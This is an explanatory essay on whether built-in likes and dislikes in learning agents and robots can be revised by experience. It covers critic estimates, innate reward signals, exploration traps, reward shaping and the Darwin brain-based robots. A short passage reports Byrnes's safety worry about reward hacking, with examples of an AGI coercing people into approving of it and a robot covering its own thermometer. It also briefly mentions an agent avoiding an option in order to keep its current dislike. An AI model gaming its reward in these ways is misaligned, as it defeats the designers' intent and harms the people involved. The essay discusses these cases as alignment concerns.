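# Whether built-in likes and dislikes in artificial agents can be revised by later learning

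## What a built-in valence is and what it means to revise one

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Designers often give such an agent likes and dislikes before it has learned anything. Suppose an engineer builds a delivery robot that backs away from anything hotter than 60 °C, because heat ruins its battery. Later, the owner moves the robot to a foundry, insulates the battery and has the robot carry castings from beside the furnace. The dislike that used to protect the robot now keeps it from doing its job. Whether the robot can learn to overcome the dislike depends on which part of the machine holds it and whether learning can change that part. The answer also depends on what counts as a change of dislike, because a robot can end up working beside a furnace for quite different reasons.

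Psychologists and roboticists usually call this valence. A thing has positive valence for an agent if it counts as good for that agent and negative valence if it counts as bad, which we can infer from what the agent approaches, avoids and learns from. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) lists valence and arousal as the two dimensions on which psychologists commonly place emotions. An innate valence is one the designer sets before the agent learns about its environment. Roboticists sometimes call an agent's innate valences its value system, which *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, a set of guidelines for brain-inspired robots, defines as a "basic assumption of what is good and bad" for the robot. An acquired valence is one a thing gains through the agent's experience, as a door might if it always opened onto a hot room.

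Even a very simple machine can meet this definition. The cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg imagined toy vehicles whose sensors drive their motors directly. A vehicle with one heat sensor, whose motor speeds up as the reading rises, will move quickly through hot places and slowly through cold ones, and an observer would say that it dislikes heat. *Robustness and plasticity in Drosophila heat avoidance* (Simões, Levy and colleagues, 2021) describes a more careful version, built in simulation. This vehicle had the dimensions of a fruit fly, two heat sensors and two motors, and an evolutionary algorithm (a program that varies a design, keeps the best variants and repeats) tuned eight of its settings. After 500 generations and 42,042 vehicles, the best ones turned back at the edge of a hot floor much as real flies do. Because the researchers ran the search, the vehicle's heat avoidance counts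 as innate. Learning cannot revise it, because the vehicle does not learn. When the researchers removed one sensor, a vehicle that strayed into the heat could get stuck there, spinning, whereas flies that had lost an antenna adapted.

Whether a built-in aversion can be revised does not depend on whether a machine feels heat as unpleasant. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) examines three recent studies that, leaving consciousness aside, report states in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that work like emotion, pleasure and pain, or welfare. Williams finds that the models have graded internal states that respond systematically to good and bad situations, but that the studies mostly did not test for what would mark those states as valence, including whether they push a model toward more or less of something. Williams also uses "valence" more narrowly, for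 a passing state such as the pain of a stubbed toe, whereas the robot's aversion to heat persists even when nothing hot is nearby.

### How an agent learns what is good

Most of the agents at issue learn by reinforcement, a form of trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, its reward, and learning adjusts the agent to raise the total over the long run. A negative reward is often called a cost. The foundry robot might get +10 for each casting it delivers and −1 for every second that its outer shell is above 60 °C. Textbooks usually describe the reward as coming from outside the agent, but Moerland and colleagues note that in animals the signal arises in the creature's own nervous system. The robot is similar, since a thermometer and a line of code inside its casing produce the −1. That line of code matters for revision because it lies outside the part of the robot that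 learning adjusts.

Reward arrives only after the agent acts, so the agent needs a forecast to choose its actions. A value estimate is a forecast of how much reward will eventually follow from a situation or an action. The robot receives no reward when it rolls onto its charging dock, but the dock should have a high value estimate because a charged robot goes on to deliver castings. The critic is the learned part of the agent that makes these forecasts, and after each outcome the learning procedure adjusts them toward the actual result. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* outlines an architecture by the computer scientist Yann LeCun in which a hard-wired module computes the agent's immediate discomfort and a trainable critic predicts that discomfort in advance.

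A world model, by contrast, predicts what will happen without rating how good it is. It might predict, for example, that the left-hand corridor leads to the furnace. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025), a paper on how people and animals come to value things, illustrates the difference with a kitchen. The world model includes the belief that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. Separately, the chocolate has a value of 10 and the fridge a value of 0. Opening the fridge is then worth 9, all of which comes from the chocolate. If the fridge is emptied, opening it is worth 0, but the liking for chocolate doesn't change.

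### Where the dislike can sit

The engineer can store the robot's dislike of heat in three places. The simplest is the critic's initial estimate, which learning can correct. Heat itself does not reduce the robot's reward, but the robot starts with a forecast of, say, −20 for approaching hot objects, as if it had already learned that such trips end badly. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* describes a similar design for a companion robot. Without prior knowledge, that robot rates all its actions as equally good. To provide what it calls innate behaviors, the paper proposes raising the initial value of certain actions in certain situations, such as recharging when the battery is low, and compares this to a baby animal that already knows how to suckle. Ordinary reinforcement learning then updates these values like any others. In the foundry, trips that end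 with a cool battery will raise the estimate above −20 if the robot makes them.

An innate signal is a fixed source of reward or cost that trains the rest of the agent. The −1 per second is one example. The critic learns from it to forecast which rooms, objects and times of day tend to bring heat. These forecasts can become very elaborate, but nothing the critic learns changes the −1, however many safe trips the agent makes. LeCun's hard-wired cost is also an innate signal, and it is designed to be unchangeable.

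Alternatively, the engineer can supply a few first associations and let the agent build later ones on them. The robot starts with little more than a link from *hot* to *harm*. It then links the furnace to heat, a red glow to the furnace and a siren to the red glow, and each new item takes its valence from the one before. According to *ISEED*, a 2026 architecture for humanoid robots, young animals start in a similar way, with early needs that already bias their attention, for instance toward social stimuli, and they accumulate experience from there.

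Since the first link is the same kind of link as the later ones, learning may well be able to rewrite it, but the links built on it need not change as a result. Rigoli recounts an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, who taught animals that a visual cue meant food and then, with no food present, that a tone meant the visual cue. Rescorla then made the food unattractive, for example by letting the animals eat their fill. They stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. The foundry robot could likewise lose its aversion to heat and keep its aversion to sirens.

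### Override, acquired valence and revision

Some months later the robot is working beside the furnace. One explanation is an override, in which the agent has come to act against an innate valence that is itself unchanged. Suppose a pickup takes six seconds in the heat. The robot incurs a penalty of 6 and receives a reward of 10, so the trip is worth making even though the penalty for heat has not changed. If the owner stops rewarding deliveries, the robot will back away again.

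*The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior* (Miyamoto, Stark and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case of such revision in mice. Thirsty mice were put in a box with two water spouts. One was scented with a component of fox feces, which mice avoid without training, and the other with an odour they like. When both spouts gave equal water, the mice favoured the pleasant one. The researchers then cut the flow from the pleasant-smelling spout to a tenth of the other's. By the sixth day, 83% of the mice were spending at least one and a half times as long at the fox-scented spout as at the other, and the preference held in test sessions without water. When the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region that tracks the value of things, using light in some mice and a drug in others, the mice shifted back toward the odour they had originally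 preferred.

Miyamoto and colleagues describe this both as an override of innate behaviour and as "updating innate valence", but the reversal fits only the first description. Even if the update happened inside the silenced region, the original aversion was still intact somewhere else, which is what override means. The groups were small, with five to eight animals each. Familiarity alone did not remove the aversion, since a separate group of mice still avoided the fox odour as before after five days of exposure to it unpaired with water.

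The innate and learned parts of a valence may simply add up, which is the working hypothesis in *Common microbehavioral "footprint" of two distinct classes of conditioned aversion*, a study of fruit-fly larvae. Larvae usually have an innate liking for odours, so under this hypothesis they avoid an odour after a bad experience with it only if the learned dislike is larger than the innate liking.

A second explanation for the robot at the furnace is that the valence that changed was never innate. The robot had learned to avoid the red glow because heat always followed it. When the owner puts up a screen, the glow no longer predicts heat, the critic's value estimate for that spot rises, and the robot moves in, though it avoids heat as much as ever. This is a change in acquired valence, and such changes can also increase avoidance. When Simões and colleagues gave real flies eight consecutive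 choices between a 25 °C floor and a 40 °C one, the flies began after about five rounds to turn back earlier, in the barely warm margin. They had most likely learned to treat slight warmth as a sign of dangerous heat. A day later the habit was gone.

Some acquired valences last longer. Rigoli describes a study by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue preceded sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that causes sickness, but the rats still pressed a lever just to see the cue. Responses that seem to have worn away can also return in a new place or after time has passed, though it is unclear whether this holds for cues that animals will work to obtain.

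The remaining possibility is revision, in which the innate valence itself changes. In a robot with a starting estimate, the −20 becomes −2, and because the critic keeps a single number for the action, the original is overwritten and cannot come back. In a robot with an innate signal, the −1 per second would have to change, and only someone with access to the code can do that, so the robot would not have learned the revision. In a robot with first associations, the link from *hot* to *harm* would have to weaken. Examples in animals are less clear. Repeated use of an addictive drug alters the brain's response to it, and chronic pain also causes long-term adaptations. Rigoli concludes that experience can change the value of innate rewards and punishments, even dramatically, but is unlikely to erase it. A valence that varies with the agent's condition does not count as revised. Food is worth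 more to a hungry rat than to a full one, but the rule behind this can stay the same.

In all three cases, an observer on the foundry floor sees a robot at a furnace. An experimenter can tell the cases apart by no longer rewarding deliveries and then offering the robot two places, the old furnace and an unfamiliar hot oven. If the reward had only overridden its aversion to heat, the robot avoids both. If it had only learned that the screened spot by the furnace is cool, it tolerates the furnace but avoids the oven. If it has lost the aversion, it tolerates both. With a machine, an experimenter can sometimes instead open the program and read the number assigned to heat, which Miyamoto and colleagues could not do with their mice.

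### Two opposite worries

One worry is that a bad innate valence may be impossible to correct. The foundry robot that is still penalized for heat that can no longer hurt it is a mild case. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, describes a more serious one in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Byrnes describes an agent trained by a fixed reward function, whose desires come to match that function more and more closely as it learns, including the function's mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the agent may kidnap people and force them to approve. This is reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The foundry robot might do it by hanging a wet cloth over its own thermometer. On Byrnes's account,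 more learning makes the problem worse, because a better learner finds more of the errors in the reward function.

The opposite worry is that a good innate valence will disappear. If the robot had only a starting estimate, months of safe trips could wear the −20 down to nothing. If the insulation then cracked, the robot would have no reason to keep its distance until the battery was already overheating. Rigoli cites a large body of evidence that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them afterwards, which offers some reassurance that values can harden with age as well as erode. But that evidence concerns acquired values, and no designer chose humans' innate ones.

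Later learning can't remove a dislike that is built into an innate signal, but it can't correct a mistake in that dislike either. It can do both if the dislike is only a starting estimate. Even an innate signal, however, guarantees only that the valence survives, not that it has any effect. Byrnes raises a version of this problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, suggesting that if an AI starts with desires to be honest and helpful alongside desires for particular outcomes, the desires for outcomes may squash the others in the long run. Similarly, a foundry robot with a large enough reward per casting would register the full penalty for every second of heat and still stay beside the furnace until it failed.

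## A starting estimate that experience can correct

If a foundry robot's dislike of heat is only a starting estimate, the robot can lose that dislike, which may be good or bad. Whether and how fast this happens depends on how the critic updates its estimates and how the robot picks its actions.

The foundry can be cut down to one repeated choice. On each step, the robot either fetches a casting from beside the furnace or waits in the corridor. Waiting pays 0, and the robot correctly rates it at 0. The designer has set the starting estimate for a furnace trip at −1, but the battery is now insulated and each trip really pays +0.5. After every trip, the critic moves its estimate part of the way toward what the trip paid:

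V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the estimate, r is the payoff and α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error that the critic corrects each time. With α = 0.1, the first trip reveals an error of 1.5, so V rises by 0.15 to −0.85. The second reveals an error of 1.35 and brings V to −0.715. Each trip closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n trips

V = r + (V₀ − r)(1 − α)ⁿ

where V₀ is the starting estimate. In this case V = 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about −0.02 after ten trips and +0.03 after eleven. From the eleventh trip on, the robot prefers the furnace to the corridor.

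A stronger dislike takes longer to wear off, but the time grows more slowly than the strength. A starting estimate of −10 turns positive after 29 trips, not the 110 that proportional growth would give. After 44 trips, the starting estimate has less than 1% of the weight in V, whatever its value.

With a constant α, the robot's thousandth trip moves the estimate as readily as its first. A critic that instead keeps a plain average of every payoff drops the designer's −1 after a single trip, because the first real payoff replaces it, but it revises its estimate more slowly as trips accumulate. Suppose the robot makes a thousand trips, each with a real payoff of −1, before the owner insulates the battery. The average then needs 2,001 good trips to turn positive, whereas the estimate of the critic with α = 0.1 still needs eleven.

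Q-learning is a common method that keeps an estimate for each action in each situation. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) restates a standard theoretical result that these estimates reach their correct values from any starting values, provided that the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable pace and the agent keeps trying every action. However, a built-in dislike of an action tends to stop the agent from trying it.

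### The avoidance trap

The calculations so far assume that the robot makes the trips. A purely greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Since −1 is less than 0, the greedy robot waits in the corridor on the first step, receives a reward of 0 as expected, and keeps waiting. It never makes the first of the eleven trips, and waiting can't reveal that its estimate of the trip's value is wrong by 1.5.

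The usual remedy is to act at random now and then. If the robot picks randomly between its two options on 5% of steps, half of those picks send it to the furnace, which is one step in 40. Eleven trips then take about 440 steps on average. This rule, called ε-greedy, makes random picks at the same rate however bad the trip looks, so a starting estimate of −10 delays the robot's change of preference only to about 1,160 steps.

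Another common rule, softmax, picks each action with a probability that falls exponentially as its estimate drops below the others. If the setting that controls randomness is 0.2, a robot that rates the furnace at −1 tries it at first about once in 150 steps. A robot that rates it at −10 tries it about once in 5 × 10²¹ steps. Under this rule, experience can correct a mild false aversion, but a strong one is practically permanent.

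An agent can get stuck on a worse action without disliking anything. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives an example with two actions that have rewards of 0.1 and 1. A greedy learner starts with both estimates at 0 and breaks ties at random, so half the time it takes the worse action first. That action's estimate then rises above 0, and the learner never tries the better one.

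When an agent's starting estimates are wrong, a mistaken dislike tends to last longer than a mistaken liking. The agent keeps choosing an option it overrates and so discovers the error, but it avoids an option it underrates and so doesn't. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They were writing about people and organizations, whose caution and resistance to change observers usually attribute to character.

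A learner can underestimate an option even if it never stops sampling it entirely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner that samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero and only one more if they did not. The option's true average is 0, with a standard deviation of 1, but the learner's expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end up below zero. A low early average keeps more weight because fewer samples follow it. If the first two samples average −1, the expected final average is −2/3, but if they average +1, the ten later samples dilute it to 1/6.

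Denrell finds that learners who weigh their evidence by the rules of probability are right on average, but most of them still underestimate an option if they sample it less when it looks bad. The bias disappears in the long run if they keep sampling.

Exploration also reduces reward when the aversion is accurate. If a furnace trip really carries a penalty of 5, the robot that acts at random on 5% of steps loses an average of 0.125 per step for as long as it explores. Designers install an aversion largely to spare the agent such trials, so exploring often enough to correct a false aversion quickly also wastes much of the benefit of an accurate one. The robot can't determine in advance which kind it has. The greedy robot stays in the corridor without any aim of protecting its present dislike, though another agent might avoid the furnace for that purpose.

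### The same curve from an innate signal

A second robot also starts with an estimate of −1. It has, in addition, an innate signal that gives it a reward of −1 for every trip into the heat, and it can learn that each casting brings +1.5, so a trip nets +0.5. Its estimate follows the same curve as the first robot's, turning positive on the eleventh trip and settling near +0.5. An engineer could not tell the two robots apart by watching them, or even by reading the furnace estimate out of their critics.

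As with any override, the difference between the robots appears once the foundry stops paying for castings. The second robot's trips then bring −1 each, and its estimate falls below zero on the fourth unpaid trip. The first robot's trips bring 0, so its estimate falls toward 0 without crossing it. The second robot's penalty for heat stayed at 1 throughout, as a drive fixed for an agent's whole life would. The avoidance trap can also block an override, because a greedy version of the second robot would never discover the 1.5.

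### When a reward works as a starting estimate

Learning does not adjust the reward, but it can undo the effects of some rewards that a designer adds. A well-understood case comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal.

Shaping can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), quotes a case from Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed toward the goal.

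The paper that the slides present gives a form of extra reward that rules this out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, have the designer give every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which works rather like height on a map. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is the amount by which the agent scales down a reward for each step it has to wait. Let the furnace bay have a potential of −20 and everywhere else a potential of 0, with γ = 0.99. On entering the bay the robot pays 19.8. On leaving it gets 20 back, which, because it arrives a step later, is worth 19.8 at the moment of entry. If the robot lingers, it receives 0.2 per step, which exactly makes up for the longer wait for its refund. However the robot goes in and out, the extra rewards add up to nothing. A fixed charge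 for heat has no refund, and that is why it can change which behaviour is best.

Ng and colleagues proved that an extra reward of this form never changes the best policy, or rule for choosing actions. The proof, as Klassen sets it out, subtracts Φ(s) from the true long-run value of each action available in situation s, which gives that action's value under the shaped reward. Since every action in s shifts by the same amount, their order stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward, apart from rescaling the original one, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

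Klassen's version of the theorem assumes a finite number of situations. If the agent does not discount future rewards (γ = 1), it also assumes that every way of acting eventually reaches an end state, where rewards stop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), which reviews shaping rewards that change during training, notes that the potential stays fixed over time in the classical result.

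Grześ found a further condition for tasks that come in separate episodes, such as games. The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, because the agent never leaves the last situation and so the potential added on arrival is never subtracted. In the counterexample, one ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are about 110 and 990, so the agent learns to prefer the ending that gives no reward.

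*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a short note that dates from 2003, links shaping rewards to starting estimates by comparing two Q-learners. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for every action in situation s. If both have the same experiences and the same learning rate, every update changes their estimates by the same amount. They also choose actions in the same way if their selection rule depends only on the differences between the estimates in a situation, as greedy, ε-greedy and softmax choice do.

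Wiewiora extends the result to related methods, but the proof covers learners that keep a separate entry for each situation and action, and a potential that stays fixed. If the potential changes during learning, the best policy stays the same but the equivalence with starting estimates no longer holds, according to earlier work cited by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

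So an engineer can write a dislike of the furnace bay into the reward, which learning never alters, and experience can still correct the dislike's effect. Whether learning can correct a built-in like or dislike depends on its form as well as on where it is stored. This dislike is a little weaker than the −1 of the earlier example, because the potential attaches to places and not to actions. A robot in the corridor at first rates the bay door no lower than any other option. It has to go through once before the −20 on the other side lowers its estimate for the door.

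The avoidance trap returns at that point. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which uses a language model to supply the shaping, states that the theorem covers where learning ends up, not how fast it gets there. A bad potential can slow learning by any amount and steer exploration away from the places worth exploring. Wiewiora had warned that an agent whose starting values are too low may need a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem to find its goal even once. In a deterministic environment, starting values that are too high keep that growth polynomial, which is far slower.

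Even perfect guidance may not be enough for an agent to learn quickly. Müller and Kudenko used the true long-run values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so that every correct move earned a shaped reward of exactly zero and every wrong move earned a penalty. Learners whose estimates started at −1 or at +1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Learners that started at zero converged quickly, though they took longer to become steady.

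In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) ran the comparison with neural networks instead of tables. Their agent saw only a small patch of a nine-by-nine grid and had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. A potential based on the shortest walkable path to the goal sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit over no shaping and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training.

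They had predicted that agents would die more often because potentials must be zero at the end of an episode. Their potentials were negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava raised the potential to zero in one step, and the agent received the whole increase as reward. Halfway along the route, that step earned about +0.5, while the best step toward the goal earned about +0.12. Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to the same total whether the agent ends in lava or at the goal, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent early in training has not learned that yet. In 20 runs with a bonus that rewarded progress and never penalized retreat, no agent learned the task.

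The path-based potential sometimes failed too. On an easier map with a wall instead of lava, and with a narrower field of view, some agents using it got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was the small rewards that an agent collects under such a potential even while standing still. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized, but the loops remained, and they don't have an explanation.

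### A starting picture of human values

Some proposals for advanced AI apply the idea of a correctable start to human values. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) begins from the view, common among AI safety researchers, that designers should not try to write down human values in full because small mistakes could have large effects. On this view, the AI should instead start out uncertain about what people value and learn by watching what they choose. One technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it.

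Sarma and Hay point out that even such an AI must begin with some rough assumptions, which they propose to draw from neuroscience. They break human values into three parts: values that humans share with other mammals, human thinking, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the first part they borrow Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems in mammalian brains: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The AI would start with something like this list and work out the rest from observation. In one thought experiment, an AI built around a mammalian core studies the world's literature and film and gradually adds the finer points of human society to its simple starting structure.

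An AI with better initial assumptions needs fewer examples, and because it acts while it is still learning, fewer examples should mean fewer harmful mistakes. Sarma and Hay describe a household robot that understands the nutritional value of the family pet but not what the pet means to the family. The robot would eventually learn this from observation, but perhaps not before it had cooked the pet.

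Watching people makes the avoidance trap less severe. The foundry robot learns about the furnace only by going there, but an AI that watches people gets evidence about an option it rates poorly whenever it sees someone take that option. The AI can still miss evidence by looking in the wrong places.

How firmly an AI holds its first assumptions can be put in numbers. Take a robot on a small farm, where, as Sarma and Hay note, the same animal may be both companion and food. The robot starts out 99 to 1 confident that the family keeps its rabbit to eat. Then it sees a child brush the rabbit, which is, say, twice as likely if the rabbit is a pet. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds by the ratio of those likelihoods, so each such observation halves them:

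new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if food) ÷ (chance of the observation if pet)

After six observations the odds are 99 to 64, still in favour of eating the rabbit. After the seventh they are 99 to 128, and the robot now thinks the rabbit is more likely to be a pet. Even if the robot starts at 999,999 to 1, it needs only 20 observations to change its mind, as long as they are separate pieces of evidence and not repeated sightings of one child brushing one rabbit on the same morning.

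Evidence cannot correct a prior of zero. If the designer never included "pet" among the possibilities, the robot gives it a probability of 0, and 0 multiplied by any amount of evidence is still 0. The robot could watch the child brush the rabbit every day for ten years and still be certain of whichever remaining explanation fits best.

It is less clear whether experience can correct the mammalian list. Sarma and Hay mostly describe it as a set of first guesses about people, which observation refines. But they also write of an AI guided by mammalian values merged with its own thinking. On that reading, the seven systems are the AI's own drives, and learning might build on them without ever revising them. As an extreme case, they allow a version with ethics fixed in advance and no value learning. Their paper contains no algorithm or experiment that would settle the question.

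Even if the list is only a first guess, it may limit what the AI can learn to believe. An AI that can represent only values built from the seven systems gives every other value a prior of zero. Sarma and Hay expect that much of what people call values comes from mammalian emotion combined with thought and history, in which case the limit would do little harm. If they are wrong about some value, the AI could correct the mistake only if its designers had assigned some probability, however small, to values not built from the seven systems.

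## Darwin V, a robot with built-in taste and learned visual preferences

Sarma and Hay left open whether an AI could revise the values it starts with. For the robot Darwin V, this depended on which connections its designers let learning change. The robot, which Olaf Sporns, Nikolaus Almássy and Gerald Edelman described in 2000, had a camera and a gripper and moved among objects marked with stripes or blobs. The gripper measured how well an object conducted electricity, which the designers called taste. At first only taste could trigger the robot's value system, the part of its simulated brain that controlled how fast other parts learned. With experience, the sight of an object came to trigger it too.

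*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) gives the equations for Darwin VII, a successor that follows the same plan. Darwin VII is a wheeled base about 40 cm across with a camera, microphones and a gripper. A cluster of computers simulates its brain, which has about 20,000 units and 450,000 connections, and sends commands to the robot by radio. Each unit represents roughly 100 real neurons and has an activity between 0 and 1.

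The robot drove around a black-walled pen scattered with 6 cm metal cubes. Cubes with stripes on top conducted electricity well and gave off a 3.9 kHz tone, while cubes with blobs conducted poorly and gave off a 3.3 kHz tone. Good conduction counted as good taste, a choice Edelman calls arbitrary. A badly conducting cube did Darwin VII no harm, whereas heat could ruin the foundry robot's battery.

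### From taste to sight

Darwin VII starts with a few fixed behaviours. It drives forward, backs away from walls, steers toward objects that stand out in brightness, and closes its gripper on any block that enters it. Once the gripper closes, a good taste excites a group of units that triggers approach, and a bad taste excites a group that triggers avoidance. The robot responds only when one group's activity exceeds the other's by 0.3.

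The connections from taste to these two groups and to the value system are fixed. Learning can change the connections to the same places from the visual and auditory areas. These connections start out too weak to trigger a response.

Suppose an untrained robot grips a striped block. The stripes produce a pattern of activity in a visual area while the taste excites the approach group and the value system. Units that respond to stripes and units that trigger approach are now active together, and the connections between them strengthen according to this rule:

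change in c = V × [η × A − ε × (c − c₀)]

Here c is the strength of a connection and c₀ is its initial strength. A depends on how active the connected units are. It is positive if the receiving unit's activity is above a threshold, negative if the unit is only weakly active, and zero if it is silent. The constant η sets how fast the connection learns, and ε sets how fast it drifts back to c₀. V is the value signal.

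V starts at 1 and never falls below it. If a taste keeps the value system fully active, Edelman's formula raises V to about 3.4 on the sixth cycle of the simulation, about 1.2 seconds in, and returns it to about 1.2 by the ninth. Bad tastes raise V just as good ones do, so the value system, despite its name, does not signal to the rest of the brain whether a block is good or bad. That information comes from the fixed connections that link good taste to approach and bad taste to avoidance.

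V multiplies the whole bracket, so with steady activity it affects how fast a connection changes but not its final strength. The connection settles at c₀ + ηA/ε, where the two terms cancel. The value signal matters because it gives the moments around a taste more weight than other moments when the robot is looking at something.

Edelman's team trained seven "subjects" that shared one body but had different random connections in their brains. At first they picked up good-tasting and bad-tasting blocks equally often. After about ten encounters, sight alone triggered their responses. After ten blocks of each kind, they gripped striped blocks and backed away from blocks with blobs more than 90% of the time. Krichmar (2002) adds in *Machine Psychology* that the subjects came to categorize blocks in similar ways although their connections changed very differently, so no single number inside the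 robots would represent "stripes" the same way in any two of them.

### When sight triggers the value system

The connections from vision to the value system follow the same learning rule. After the robot has tasted enough striped blocks, the sight of stripes raises V before it tastes the block. Stripes then attract the robot and also speed up learning about whatever else is present. Krichmar reports that Darwin VII showed second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains its effect from another learned cue, as the tone did for Rescorla's animals.

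The idea goes back to a computer simulation without a robot. In *Value-dependent selection in the brain* (1994), Friston, Tononi and colleagues, including Sporns and Edelman, distinguished innate value, which evolution has tied to certain cues, from acquired value. Their model first learned to turn its gaze toward a visual stimulus. When they then made the inputs to the value system itself modifiable, the model's performance improved.

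In a further test, the model learned to tell sounds apart although no sound brought it a direct reward. It learned only from the value that the visual stimulus had already acquired. It still learned when the sounds came with a slight punishment, so an acquired valence could override a mild innate one.

According to Wu, in *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling*, the researchers also tested the 1994 model without acquired value by cutting the connection from the visual area to the part of the simulated brain that gathers value information. The cut model learned more slowly than the intact one, but it could still learn a visual preference by strengthening its direct connections from vision to eye movement whenever an innate signal arrived. Acquired value was therefore necessary for this learning only when the innate signal was missing.

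Acquired value can also sustain itself. In Darwin VII the threshold for strengthening a connection moves toward the square of the receiving unit's activity, which is smaller than the activity itself when that activity is between 0 and 1. If the sight of blobs holds a unit in the avoidance group at 0.7, the threshold moves to 0.49, and the connection from blobs to that unit keeps getting stronger until the drift back to c₀ balances it. Each time the robot sees blobs and retreats, it can reinforce its dislike of them without tasting anything. Wu uses a thought experiment, not results from the model, to argue that the intact 1994 model would keep a learned fear indefinitely in the same way, while the cut one would slowly lose it.

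### Swapping the good and bad blocks

Swapping the tastes after training, so that stripes taste bad and blobs taste good, would test whether the robot can change its preferences. Edelman reports that experiments on these devices included such reversal learning, but gives no figures for it.

The set-up suggests that the robot would learn the two halves of the reversal at different speeds. It still grips striped blocks, so it gets bad tastes from the first one onward. With blobs it faces the avoidance trap, although its errors keep it from getting stuck completely. If it responds correctly 90% of the time and every error is a grip, it tastes one blob block in ten, so it needs about 100 encounters to get the ten good tastes that its original training provided for stripes.

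The robot's earlier liking for stripes can also keep it from reacting to a bad taste for a while. Suppose a striped block's bad taste drives the avoidance group to 0.8, but earlier training makes the sight of stripes hold the approach group at 0.6. The difference of 0.2 is below the 0.3 that triggers a response, so the robot does not back away. It would back away from an unmarked block with the same taste.

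Whatever its outcome, the reversal changes only learned likes and dislikes. The robot comes to like the sight of blobs because blobs now taste good, and good conduction tastes good throughout. To make the robot dislike good conduction, someone would have to rewire the connections from taste to the approach and avoidance groups.

Darwin VII also lacks a signal for outcomes that are worse than expected. If a striped block tastes bad, V rises as it would for any taste and speeds up whatever change the current activity favours. Later robots had a signal closer to the critic's error in the foundry example. *Neuromodulation and plasticity in an autonomous robot* describes one whose value signal turns negative at the moment when an expected reward is late or missing.

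Darwin X, which Edelman describes alongside Darwin VII, learns from the difference between successive predictions of reward. It had to find a platform that its camera could not see but that an infrared sensor could detect from directly above. For example, if the value system's activity drops from 0.8 to 0.1 because the platform is not where the robot predicted, the learning signal is −0.7 and the connections responsible weaken. Across nine subjects, the median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 in the last four. When the team removed the platform, a trained Darwin X searched mainly where the platform had been, much as a rat does. The place therefore kept its learned value for a time after the reward was gone, even though the learning signal could be negative.

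### The objection from Sussex

In *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, Marieke Rohde and Ezequiel Di Paolo of the University of Sussex criticize this kind of design, in which one module judges how well things are going and the rest of the system learns from its judgments. They argue that such a module is rigid, works only if its input and output channels stay intact, and can handle only situations that its designers foresaw. They also think that it rules out genuinely new values. Their targets include earlier work by Edelman's group, whose theory treats value systems as products of evolution that are in place before birth.

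To support the argument, they evolved a simulated agent with two wheels and two light sensors, each of which detected only whether a light was in range. The agent had to approach lights and produce a signal that tracked how close it was to them. In the simplest successful agent, the signal was about 0 when neither sensor or only the right one detected a light, 0.5 when both did, and 0.8 when only the left one did.

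This absurd-looking measure of closeness worked because of how the agent moved. It turned right until it found the light, approached with the light drifting in and out of the right sensor's range, and then circled counterclockwise, which kept the light on its left.

Rohde and Di Paolo then froze this signal and evolved only the three connections from the sensors to the motors, using the signal's output as the score. Within 50 generations the agent was avoiding lights. The signal had rewarded light on the left only, and once the agent moved differently, that pattern no longer meant it was close to the light. They call this semantic drift.

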